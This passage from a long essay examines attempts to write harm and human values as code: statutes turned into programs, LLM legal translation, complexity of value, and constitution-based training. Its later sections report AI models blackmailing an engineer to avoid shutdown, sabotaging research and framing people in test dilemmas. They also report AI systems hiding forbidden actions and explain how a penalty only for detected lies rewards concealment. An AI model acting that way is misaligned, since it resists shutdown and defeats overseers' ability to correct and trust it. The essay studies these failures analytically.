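so some uncertainty always remains.

Mutual information is known never to exceed entropy, and the two are equal when the specification settles every case. Young has to prove that they are never equal. The proof sketch assumes this conclusion, because it starts from the premise that harm is external to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks. The definition of checkmate is also external to any chess program, since it comes from the rules of the game, but a short program can classify every position correctly. Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about the territory, but a map can leave out a great deal and still show correctly which side of a border each town is on.

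Young also proposes the ratio $I(O;I)/H(O)$ as a measure of how well aligned a system is. A specification that labelled every harmful act harmless and every harmless act harmful would score a perfect 1, because reversing its labels would give the correct ones.

Young's argument from disagreement is more convincing. If $P(m)$ is the share of people who give a word the meaning $m$, the word's *semantic entropy* is $-\sum_m P(m)\log P(m)$, which is zero only when everyone means the same thing. Young's example is a medical system that has to minimise harm and can treat either one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries. Some people would want it to prevent the worst individual injury, and others to prevent the most injury in total. No single specification can match both views. However, this argument conflicts with the theorem's assumption that there is one true classification.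 Young presents the consequences of semantic entropy as conjectures, and concedes that others could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference.

A complete specification has therefore not been proved impossible, though it may be. Young advises building systems that recognise uncertain cases and keeping people able to oversee them, which is sensible whether or not the impossibility is proved. Young also suggests that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. Weld and Etzioni's rule about backups is easier still to specify, because checking whether a file is on the backup tape doesn't require agreement about what harm is.

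## Statutes and benefit rules written as programs

Programmers have been turning statutes into code since the 1970s, and tax and benefit agencies run such programs every day. Law therefore has the longest record of two problems that would also arise with a written definition of harm. It is unclear which cases some words cover, and some rules are too long for anyone to check in one sitting.

### The British Nationality Act as a logic program

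In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, spent two months translating the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without expert legal help. Her translation covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in about 500 rules. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how it worked.

Under section 1(1), people born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect are citizens if, at the time of their birth, their mother or father was a citizen or was settled in the country. In Prolog, a language in which a program is a list of logical rules, a simplified version is:

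```prolog
citizen(X) :-
    born_in_uk(X),
    birth_date(X, D),
    on_or_after_commencement(D),
    parent(P, X),
    ( citizen_on(P, D) ; settled_in_uk_on(P, D) ).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a semicolon means "or". To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program works backwards from the conclusion. It searches for a rule or fact that establishes each condition, and prompts the user when it finds neither. It can then list the rules it used, so anyone who disagrees with the answer can find the step they object to.

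Sergot and colleagues repeatedly had to change rules they had already written when they reached later sections of the Act. For example, the Act counts a man as the father only of his legitimate children, but section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry. Whether someone is a parent therefore depends on the date, so every rule that mentioned parents had to change. They saw no alternative to this trial and error, because nobody can justify a specification as rigorously as a program derived from it.

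Exceptions were mostly easy to handle. The program treats a statement as false if every attempt to prove it fails (*negation as failure*), so if it cannot show that an exception applies to someone, it assumes that none does. This is reasonable where the Act lists all the exceptions, but it gave the wrong answer for abandoned babies. A newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either qualified, so it concludes that neither did, takes this as showing the contrary, and refuses the baby citizenship. This is the opposite of the Act's purpose. The repaired program can conclude that neither parent qualified only after someone has identified both, and it asks the user about their status.

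The Act also contains phrases it does not define, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse". Sergot and colleagues took the simplest approach, which was to assume that the condition holds and attach it to the answer. The program reports that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and a person still has to judge whether he is. They considered adding rules of thumb drawn from past cases but left them out. Their method worked because most questions under the Act depend on dates, places and parentage, and the undefined phrases come up only at the lowest level of detail.

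### Vehicles in the park

Philosophers of language and law had explained why a longer definition would not remove this problem. In 1945 Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of *open texture*, which means that the definition of an ordinary word does not settle in advance how it applies to unforeseen cases. People use the word "cat" without difficulty, but they would not know what to call an animal that looked like a cat but grew gigantic, or came back to life after dying. A better definition could cover those two cases, but nobody could list all the others.

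H. L. A. Hart applied a similar idea to law in 1958, using the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a legal word has a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra" of doubtful cases, which a judge has to decide on grounds other than the word's meaning.

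Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the core depends on what a rule is for. Suppose local patriots want to put a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. In another of Fuller's examples, a rule forbids sleeping in a railway station. One passenger nods off while sitting upright, waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The rule seems meant to stop people like the second passenger, even though only the first is asleep.

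A defender of Hart can answer that the rule does cover the truck, and a council that allows the memorial is making an exception. A programmer has the same problem whichever side is right. A function `is_vehicle(x)` that checks for wheels and an engine returns "true" for the truck without marking the case as unusual. A programmer who thinks of roller skates can make the function return "unsure" for them, but this helps only with doubts that somebody foresaw.

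Sergot and colleagues attached a condition to the answer, but a reward function can't do this during training, because the training procedure needs a number. Either someone must decide beforehand what counts as a vehicle, or a person or another model must judge each case as it comes up. Unforeseen cases also matter more in training than in court, because training can make a rare, wrongly scored case common.

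### Checking code against the statute

Some laws contain few everyday concepts like "vehicle" and are hard to program because they amount to long calculations with a difficult structure. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) reports that France computed its income tax with 80,000 lines of code in the tax office's own language, plus 6,000 lines of C, and that only a handful of experts could audit it. In French agencies, lawyers write a specification explaining the law, and programmers work from it, often without ever looking at the statute. The lawyers then write test cases to check the program, but budgets limit the number and quality of these tests.

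Catala is a programming language meant to let lawyers take part in the checking. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with each paragraph followed by the code that implements it. A programmer writes the code while a lawyer sits alongside and compares it with the paragraph above. The language also follows the usual order of a statute, which starts with a general rule and adds exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, exempts up to $250,000 of the profit from selling a home, and a later paragraph raises the limit for certain married couples. In simplified Catala:

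```
# paragraph (b)(1)
definition cap equals $250,000

# paragraph (b)(2)(A)
exception definition cap
  under condition joint_return and requirements_met
  consequence equals $500,000
```

In most languages, a programmer would combine the two paragraphs into one instruction and test for couples first, so a lawyer could no longer match each paragraph to its own code. If two exceptions apply at once and neither has priority, Catala stops and reports where both are.

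Merigoux and colleagues translated the rules for French family benefits, in 27 articles of the Social Security Code, into a program of about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. They ran test cases through their program and a state-sponsored online simulator, and found no differences. Then they read the simulator's source code, 365 lines of Python from a project called OpenFisca, and found an error. Under article L755-12, the income cap does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories, but the Python code applied it to them. OpenFisca corrected the error after the researchers reported it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) places the error in the benefit agency's production software, but the researchers found it in the simulator's code, so it does not follow that any family received the wrong amount.

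In four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers, Merigoux and colleagues translated about 15 percent of section 121 of the US tax code, producing 350 lines that include the text of the law. At that pace the rest of the section would take another 45 hours, although they expected it to be easier. They thought a small team could translate the whole US tax code in a few years. They do not give the hours spent on family benefits.

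Merigoux and colleagues also tested how well lawyers could audit the code. Eighteen French law students with no programming experience read the code for the first paragraph of section 121, in which the researchers had replaced one ≤ with ≥. After 10 minutes of reading and 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students were willing to certify that the code did exactly what the law required. Only two of the seven had spotted the error. The researchers found this very encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and the students were reading foreign law. But the other five approved a short piece of faulty code with the statute in front of them.

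Even an everyday word like "month" can need a precise definition. One month after 31 January could be the last day of February or the first of March. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a tool that checks whether a Catala program's result depends on which date is used. *CUTECat* (2024) adds automatic test generation, which should help catch rare exceptions like the one OpenFisca missed.

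### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of help at home a disabled or elderly person would get from Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state then began using a formula called RUGs, which calculated the hours from an assessment of the person. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials had approved the state's new care programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool.

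About 8,000 people were in the programme. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the case against the state, told the radio station KHOZ that about half of them lost hours (*Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*). According to TechTonic Justice's *Medicaid Home-Based Care* (2025), people with conditions such as cerebral palsy and quadriplegia faced cuts of 20 to 50 percent. Both figures for the cuts come from critics of the system. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) describes clients who went without meals and sat in their own waste.

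Many of these cuts were what the formula was supposed to produce, but the software also contained mistakes. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reported that the company installing the software had used a version that did not account for diabetes. The program also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few.

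These errors were hard to see from outside. A person who lost hours could not tell whether the formula, the assessor's answers or a coding mistake was responsible, because all three led to the same letter reporting fewer hours. Thousands of people lost hours at once, so a few hundred wrong results did not stand out. The nurses no longer set the hours, and Legal Aid complained that the officials in charge did not understand the system well enough to explain it. The mistakes came to light because people sued and their lawyers could question those who had built and run the system.

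The state lost a federal case because it had not given people proper notice of their cuts. The Associated Press (2018) reported that in May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the formula because the state had not given adequate public notice before adopting it. With proper public notice, a state might have won on that point even if its program had the same faults. Arkansas also could not simply return to its old method, because a federal official told the state in an email that it could not let nurses use their discretion to set hours, as reported in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

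### Language models as translators

Because translating a statute by hand is slow, researchers have tried using language models to do it. In *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) had models translate French law into Catala, and 88.8 percent of the code from GPT-4.1 was syntactically valid. Valid code can still misstate the law, though. In one of their examples, a smaller model reproduced a housing-benefit rule almost perfectly but applied it until the end of December 2023 instead of stopping at the start of October. Lorenzo and colleagues measured how similar the models' code was to the correct code, and a mistake like that barely changes such a measure.

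Studies that run the code find many such errors. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), all the programs that Claude wrote for legal problems ran after a round of fixes, but 25.5 percent of the answers were wrong. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) asked models to translate both the statute and the facts of a case into Prolog. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had the best score on the hardest tax calculations, at 44.4 percent.

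In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) compared GPT-5.1's translations of Dutch planning law with the programs behind a government website where people check whether they need a permit. Graus helped the model considerably by giving it the list of inputs and outputs, but its programs still agreed with the official ones on an average of only 51 to 53 percent of test cases. The tests weighted rare and common combinations of facts equally, so this figure may understate how often an ordinary applicant would get the right answer. One program, about wind-turbine noise, had nearly the same structure as the official one, so a reviewer who compared the two diagrams would probably have approved it, but it gave the same result in only 30 percent of cases.

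The newest models do much better on tax forms. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn American tax forms and their instructions into code, with one function for each line. They then let the models correct the code using example returns, either by general debugging or by finding the lines with wrong values and rewriting only those. The final test used returns that accountants wrote separately. A return counted as correct only if every line was right.

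| Model | First attempt | After general debugging | After line-by-line repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for 2025 forms. On the 2024 forms, GPT-5.5 got 91.4 percent of lines right after line-by-line repair but only 35.3 percent of returns, mainly because it had mistranslated the line that computes the refund. In a long program where each step uses the result of the one before, a fault can affect most users even when the score per line is high.

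A perfect score also leaves some of the code unchecked, because the test returns exercised only about 73 percent of the program's branches. So Han and colleagues took 50 lines written by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each was equivalent to the reference code for every possible input. They succeeded for 43. Six of the other seven proofs failed because of the model's mistakes, and one failed because of a mistake in the human-written reference, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 allowance instead of $200,000.

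Tax forms are easier to turn into code than statutes because the tax authority has already done much of the interpretation. Sarah Lawsky, a legal scholar whose work inspired Catala, points out in Communications of the ACM that forms are not direct translations of the law. Code that follows a form exactly therefore reproduces any mistake the authority made in writing the form.

An auditor without a reference program can compare several translations of the same law. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models translate ten provisions of EU law into logical rules. For each pair of translations, a solver searched for every combination of facts on which they gave different answers, and a language model turned a selection of these into short stories for a lawyer to read. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare disagreed on at least one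 case.

Some disagreements came from errors. In one case, a model required two conditions for a contract term to count as not individually negotiated, when either was enough. Other disagreements came from ambiguity in the law. Eight models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. The answer depends on how one reads an exception for law enforcement, which the European Commission and civil-society groups also read differently. The method found the contract error only because some models had avoided it, and it missed an error that two of the models shared in the same provision.

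### What an auditor can compare the code with

When Merigoux and colleagues found that their program and OpenFisca gave different results for overseas families, they could settle the matter by reading article L755-12. The dispute over police use of face analysis is harder, but a court can eventually decide it, and programmers will have to follow the decision even if they disagree with it. If two teams wrote reward functions for human values and disagreed about whether leaving no tip harms a waiter, they would have no statute or court to settle the question. They could survey people, but the answers would differ, and the teams would have to choose whose answers to use.

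A statute gives auditors an authoritative text to check a program against, but that text may itself be a poor statement of what lawmakers wanted. Sergot and colleagues noticed that the British Nationality Act makes no provision for an abandoned baby whose parents turn up later and prove not to qualify. Parliament can amend the Act, and in the meantime a judge can consider its purpose, but programmers have to wait for one of them to act before changing the code. Sometimes there is no authoritative text to use. In Arkansas the formula was in effect the rule, and until the state published it, people outside the government had nothing to compare the program with. Auditors of a reward function are usually in a similar position, though they may be able to learn from the designers' notes what the code was meant to do.

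*Closing the Loop* proposes to use these advantages by translating law into a formal language and rewarding legal AI systems for answers that agree with the translation. This could suit a model that gives tax advice, since its answers can be judged by a public standard. The model would still learn any errors in the translation, such as a benefit that runs three months too long. The law also sets only a minimum for most behaviour. An assistant can be rude, lazy and misleading without breaking any statute, so a reward for legality would leave out most of what people want from it.

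## Programs meant to express human values as a whole

Fairness, harm and tax law each cover only part of what people care about. A very capable AI system acting on its own would need goals that cover all of it, and a few people have tried to write such goals as a program. Others argue that no short program could work, and that developers should leave words like "honest" in ordinary language for a language model to interpret.

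### The argument that values are complex

The main objection to short programs is what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called "complexity of value". According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an AI system that had to do the right thing without learning anything more from people would need goals containing a large amount of information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

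"Complex" has an exact meaning here. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x)=\min\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\},$$

where $U$ is the computer or language that runs the program $p$. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity, because one line of code can print them. A million letters drawn at random almost certainly have high complexity, because the program has to contain nearly all of them. Yudkowsky's thesis is that a function ranking outcomes as people's values do is more like the random letters.

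One of the argument's three premises is that values consist of many independent facts. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Even one entry on such a list is hard to define. In a hypothetical example on Arbital, someone explains "worthwhile happiness" to an AI system. The system first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds something the earlier ones did not imply, such as the importance of having real friends rather than imaginary ones.

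Reducing the list to happiness could lose the other values on it, even if most of them are means to happiness. Giving people more freedom often makes them happier, for example, but a powerful system that cared only about happiness would look for the most effective way to produce it. That might be a large number of brains set to maximum pleasure, with no freedom at all.

Another premise is that no clever principle will shorten the list. Arbital supports this with a counting argument. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, and each produces at most one string, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of $n$ bits can be shortened by more than 10 bits. This is weak evidence about values, because they are not a random choice from all possible strings. English text isn't random either, and ordinary software can compress a novel to less than half its size. The failure of past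 attempts is better evidence. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to the compression of sensory information. Few people accept either reduction.

The last premise is that value is *fragile*, meaning that a small omission can lose most of it. Arbital's example is a specification of a good life that is right except that it omits the need for a conscious being to live it. How much value an omission loses depends on how values combine. Suppose people care about safety and freedom, and a program can divide 100 units of effort between them, $x$ for safety and $y$ for freedom. Its author forgot freedom, so the program puts all 100 units into safety.

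| How people value the two | Best possible | With freedom forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| $x+y$ | 100 | 100 |
| $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$ | 14.1 | 10 |
| $\sqrt{xy}$ | 50 | 0 |

The omission causes no loss in the first case, a 29 percent loss in the second and a total loss in the third. Values could therefore be complex without being very fragile. Showing that most of them combine as in the last row would require a separate argument.

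To refute the thesis, someone would have to produce a short specification and a reliable way of knowing that an AI system pursuing it would achieve enough of what matters. The mere existence of such a program would not be enough. Arbital describes a tiny program that finds human values by re-running evolution until something like humanity appears. This program does not count as a refutation because it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard billions of thinking species.

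The thesis covers only goals written out directly. Its author explains in a comment on the page that it leaves open "meta" solutions, in which a program works out people's values by studying them or asks when an instruction is ambiguous. Arbital compares hand-coding happiness to hand-coding a rule that recognises cats in pictures. Programmers never managed to write a good rule by hand, but they did write fairly short programs that learn one from examples.

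### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI (2019) is a meta solution written as code. It takes a causal model of the world and models of people's brains, and computes what those people would value. It contains no definition of happiness or fairness. Ku wrote it in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, partly because a compiler would catch errors that could go unnoticed in a philosophical essay.

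The program works in four stages:

1. It finds the decision algorithm that each brain carries out, described in terms of beliefs and preferences. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure and give a compact account of its behaviour. It should also be "charitable", which means portraying the person as reasonably coherent and rational.
2. It works out what the brain's concepts refer to. Sensations refer to their own occurrence, and the program builds the meanings of other concepts from them by logical and causal combinations.
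3. It works out what each person would value if they decided better by their own standards. To do this, it simulates many ways the brain could develop, and gives more weight to those that satisfy the person's standards for deciding what to value, without unrelated changes from noise or bias.
4. It combines everyone's values into one ranking of outcomes.

For a smoker who wishes they did not want cigarettes, the first stage might find both the craving and a standard that counts against it, and the third would favour the futures in which the standard prevails over the craving.

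The first stage has to choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour. A smoker, for example, might value cigarettes more than health, or value health more but have little self-control. Ku's requirements of compactness and charity are meant to settle such cases. The claim that they select what the person really values is philosophical, and running the program could not confirm it.

Nobody can run the whole program. Ku assumed unlimited computing power and a complete model of the world and the adult brains in it. The code considers how each brain would respond to every possible input. Even a device with only 300 on-off inputs has $2^{300}$ possible input combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The code also uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is impossible to compute in general even with unlimited time, though Ku suggested replacing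 it with an approximation.

Ku reported that about 42 percent of the procedures, generally the easier ones, had an automated test. Writing the tests had uncovered more bugs, mostly minor, and Ku expected the untested parts to contain others. Code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. These tests also only verify that the code works as intended. Validating the program would require a brain whose true values were already known and a way to compare those values with the program's output.

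Readers had trouble assessing the program. One spent about an hour on the code and was still unsure whether it explained where the models of the world and the brains would come from. The code takes them as given. Another asked how the program could tell a distortion of someone's values from the values themselves, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that the person's own higher standards did not cause. This makes the definition more exact, but a reader still has to trust that the first stage identifies those standards correctly.

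One reader did find that the program ranked outcomes from best to worst without recording how much better one was than another, so it could not choose between the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed and planned to rank gambles as well. Readers could easily have missed that gap in an essay about what people would value on reflection, so the precision had some practical use. However, the fault was in the fourth stage, which resembles familiar economics, and it is much harder to find a reader who can check a formal theory of what thoughts refer to.

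### The ethics calculator and the names of its variables

Sean Sweeney's ethics calculator (2024) is a Python program. The user writes an input file listing the changes that each option in a decision would cause. The program gives each change a value and recommends the option with the best total. The program covers at least 35 kinds of change, including someone dying, the extinction of a species, emotional abuse of a child, going against one's conscience and upholding justice. Sweeney's framework is utilitarian, meaning it adds up good and bad effects. It counts experiences that people regard as positive, as well as the effects of violating rights and of raising or lowering self-esteem.

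A miniature version, with invented weights, could be:

```python
weights = {"death": -1000, "pain": -20, "justice_upheld": 50}

def value(option):
    return sum(weights[change] * n for change, n in option.items())
```

An option that upholds justice once and causes one pain is worth 30 points. If a programmer replaced `justice_upheld` with `x3` throughout the code and the input files, every answer would stay the same, because the word "justice" only helps people read the program. If the person who writes the input file counts a public shaming as upholding justice, the program adds 50 points.

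A commenter made this objection to Sweeney, calling the code a set of "suggestively-named variables" with nothing to attach them to reality. The variables lack *grounding*, the link between a variable in a program and the thing in the world it is named after. The cleaning robot's `dirty_tiles` had some grounding because a camera set its value, although the link failed when the robot faced the wall. In Sweeney's program, a person supplies all the grounding by filling in the file.

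Sweeney replied that the grounding could come later. He thinks the first AI systems with human-level abilities won't be able to work out a consistent system of ethics, so it would help if a person had one ready. The AI could then connect the calculator to its understanding of the world as its knowledge grew. He lists what such an AI would need, including ways to estimate people's self-esteem, how much someone is to blame for being in danger, and how badly an act goes against a person's conscience. He suggests that neural networks might estimate some of these.

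The British Nationality Act program also left some judgements, such as "good character", to a person, but it seldom needed them. Many of the calculator's inputs are moral judgements. If a neural network determines whether an act upholds justice and how much blame each person deserves, most of the ethical judgement happens in the network, before the readable Python runs.

Sweeney told readers that the program ran but that some of its equations were placeholders and they should not trust its output. He planned to try it on many situations and adjust the equations until it stopped giving "crazy" recommendations, such as imprisoning millions of members of an ethnic group to prevent future conflict. He also thought it would be crazy for a self-driving car to always sacrifice its passenger for a pedestrian, because people could then commit murder by jumping in front of cars.

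Putting numbers on ethical choices exposes contradictions that people might otherwise miss. But this again means tuning weights by trial and error, with moral intuitions used to judge the results. Even with fixed weights, 35 kinds of change would have 34 independent exchange rates, and very different weights could give sensible answers to the same few dozen test cases. Another result Sweeney calls crazy is that nobody should have children because life involves suffering. Most people would agree that this is crazy, but some philosophers defend it, and tuning the weights to exclude it means siding against them.

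He also proposed that a weaker AI could use the same calculator to check a stronger one. This might detect when the stronger AI departed from the formula, but it would miss any mistake in the formula itself, because both AIs would be using the same one.

### Simple drives and learned values

Ku and Sweeney both wanted a program whose output was a judgement about what is good. Steven Byrnes, the critic of trial-and-error debugging, thinks a reward function doesn't have to produce such a judgement. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he compares it to the human brain's innate drives, such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". People start with these drives and develop their detailed values, including their opinions on moral dilemmas, by learning and thinking over a lifetime. Byrnes believes a future AI built on similar principles could do the same.

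He estimates that the drives behind compassion and following social norms are equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of readable Python. This is a guess, since nobody has seen the code. If he is roughly right, a short program can produce complex values when it runs inside a powerful learner in the right environment. That weakens the inference from "values are complex" to "a hand-written reward function is hopeless", but it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's thesis, which is about systems that learn nothing further from people.

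The human example is only moderately reassuring. Byrnes claims only that people have good values at least sometimes, and some people lack compassion almost entirely. Human drives also developed among people of roughly equal strength who needed one another, so they are weak evidence about a system far more powerful than everyone around it.

Byrnes also says that nobody knows what the code should be. He expects that any reward function people could write today would produce an AI that does not care whether humans live or die. He thinks an automated search wouldn't help, because every candidate in any search space people could now define would fail. In the comments on the post, one person pointed out that 500 lines of Python can have unintended best solutions, just as a vague instruction can. Another agreed that almost all possible 500-line programs would be bad, and nobody in the discussion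 offered a way to find the good ones.

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of a designer who wants to penalise lying. The code can apply the penalty only when something detects the lie, so "a penalty for lying" and "a penalty for getting caught lying" are the same program. Suppose the system gains 3 points for a lie and loses 10 if the lie is caught. If one lie in five is caught, lying gains an average of 1 point. If half are caught, lying loses an average of 2, and the system can do better either by being honest or by hiding its lies better. A variable called `lied` would be badly grounded because it would record only detected lies.

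Byrnes therefore thinks the reward must be "non-behaviourist", meaning it depends on what the system is thinking as well as what it visibly does. He suspects that human compassion works this way, and he is studying the brain to find out how.

If he is right, the usual checks would not be enough. Knox and colleagues could imagine two car trips and work out which one the code scored higher. A list of innate drives might produce odd rankings in such a test and still lead to a decent adult, or produce sensible rankings and lead to a ruthless one. An auditor would have to predict what values a particular learner would form over years of experience, and the code, though short enough to read in an afternoon, would reveal little about them.

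### A language model as the value function

Large language models offer another way round the problem, because they can already apply words like "harm" and "fair" to cases that nobody listed. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make people more optimistic. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Barnett expected developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good or bad and use the answer as a "human value function" about as good as ordinary human judgement.

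The argument depends on separating three things: an AI system that understands human values, a function that people can consult to get a value for any outcome, and an AI system that cares about human values. A system that understands human values does not necessarily provide the function, since it might lie or stay silent. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 was close to providing the function, but did not claim that it cared about human values.

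Barnett was criticizing a group of researchers at MIRI. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a man asks a magic device to get his mother out of a burning building, which he defines as increasing her distance from the building's centre. The device could meet that definition by blowing the building up. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett took both examples as evidence that MIRI had expected stating what people want to be hard, and he thought a language model would be unlikely to make such mistakes.

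One reply was that MIRI had always thought the main difficulty was getting an AI to care. Soares had written that most of the problem was directing a powerful mind at any chosen goal, rather than choosing the goal. Another commenter recalled predicting in 2021 or 2022 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions, so GPT-4's answers were no surprise. Barnett showed, by quoting MIRI's older writing, that its researchers had also described specification as hard. But Barnett conceded that their current arguments matter far more than whether their arguments from ten years earlier were mistaken.

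A more important reply is that the model's answers, though good on ordinary questions, might not stay good if a powerful system searched for whatever scored highest. A supporter can answer that the judgements are fine in practice and will keep improving. The two sides could both be right, since in the earlier example of 1,000 outcomes, a function that was right about 999 of them still led its user to the one it got wrong.

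Barnett's argument also does not refute the complexity thesis. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the whole program, which here includes the language model. A model with 35 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Only some of that concerns values, but nobody knows how to extract the relevant part as readable code. Barnett accepts that values are too complex to write out by hand and concludes that AI systems should learn them, which is an easier task than it once seemed.

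### Training with a constitution

Anthropic uses this approach to train its Claude models. It describes how Claude should behave in a document it calls a constitution, and uses language models to turn the text into training data. The first version was a list of short principles, including an instruction for a model to choose the response that was "as harmless and ethical as possible". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is about 22,000 words long and explains the reasons for many of its instructions. It sums up the aim as a model that is "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world".

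A constitution for a language model doesn't define its terms precisely enough for ordinary code to apply them. The forum post *Constitutional AI Alignment* describes a constitution as a "verbal pointer", a fairly small text that picks out concepts the model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing. According to Anthropic's account, which the post quotes, Claude writes material that helps later models learn the constitution, conversations in which it is relevant, and responses that fit its values. Claude also ranks possible responses, and such rankings can supply a reward.

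*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several kinds of training carry over to new situations. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different sets of written conversations and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Text length is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

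| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with better reasons for resisting | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

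Examples of correct behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that explained the behaviour helped much more. Conversations in which a person has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice were the least like the test, but they were the most efficient. The model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

To produce the advice, Claude drafted a scenario and a response, then rewrote the response while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Leaving out the rewrite raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1 percent to 19 percent. The constitution was the same in both cases, so someone who read only the constitution could not have predicted which model would behave better.

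The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. With a large enough set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected good examples with the preference model from Claude's training than when they used a language model that they had told what to look for. They think the preference model was poor at judging proper behaviour in these situations. A developer who relied on its scores would have chosen the wrong examples with no sign of an error.

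This is fairly good evidence that a readable text, used well, can improve behaviour in situations it doesn't mention, though it comes from only a few dilemmas and mostly from small and mid-sized models from one company. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating. They list making rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem.

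A later assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), was more cautious. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found narrow improvement when they trained on situations close to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

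### Strong optimisation against a learned judge

Byrnes does not think a language model or any other learned judge could serve as the reward for the AI systems he worries about. He argues that learned judges work today because developers optimise against them only mildly. When a company trains a language model on people's preferences, it usually adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training then maximises

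$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the judge's score, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and KL measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from it. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

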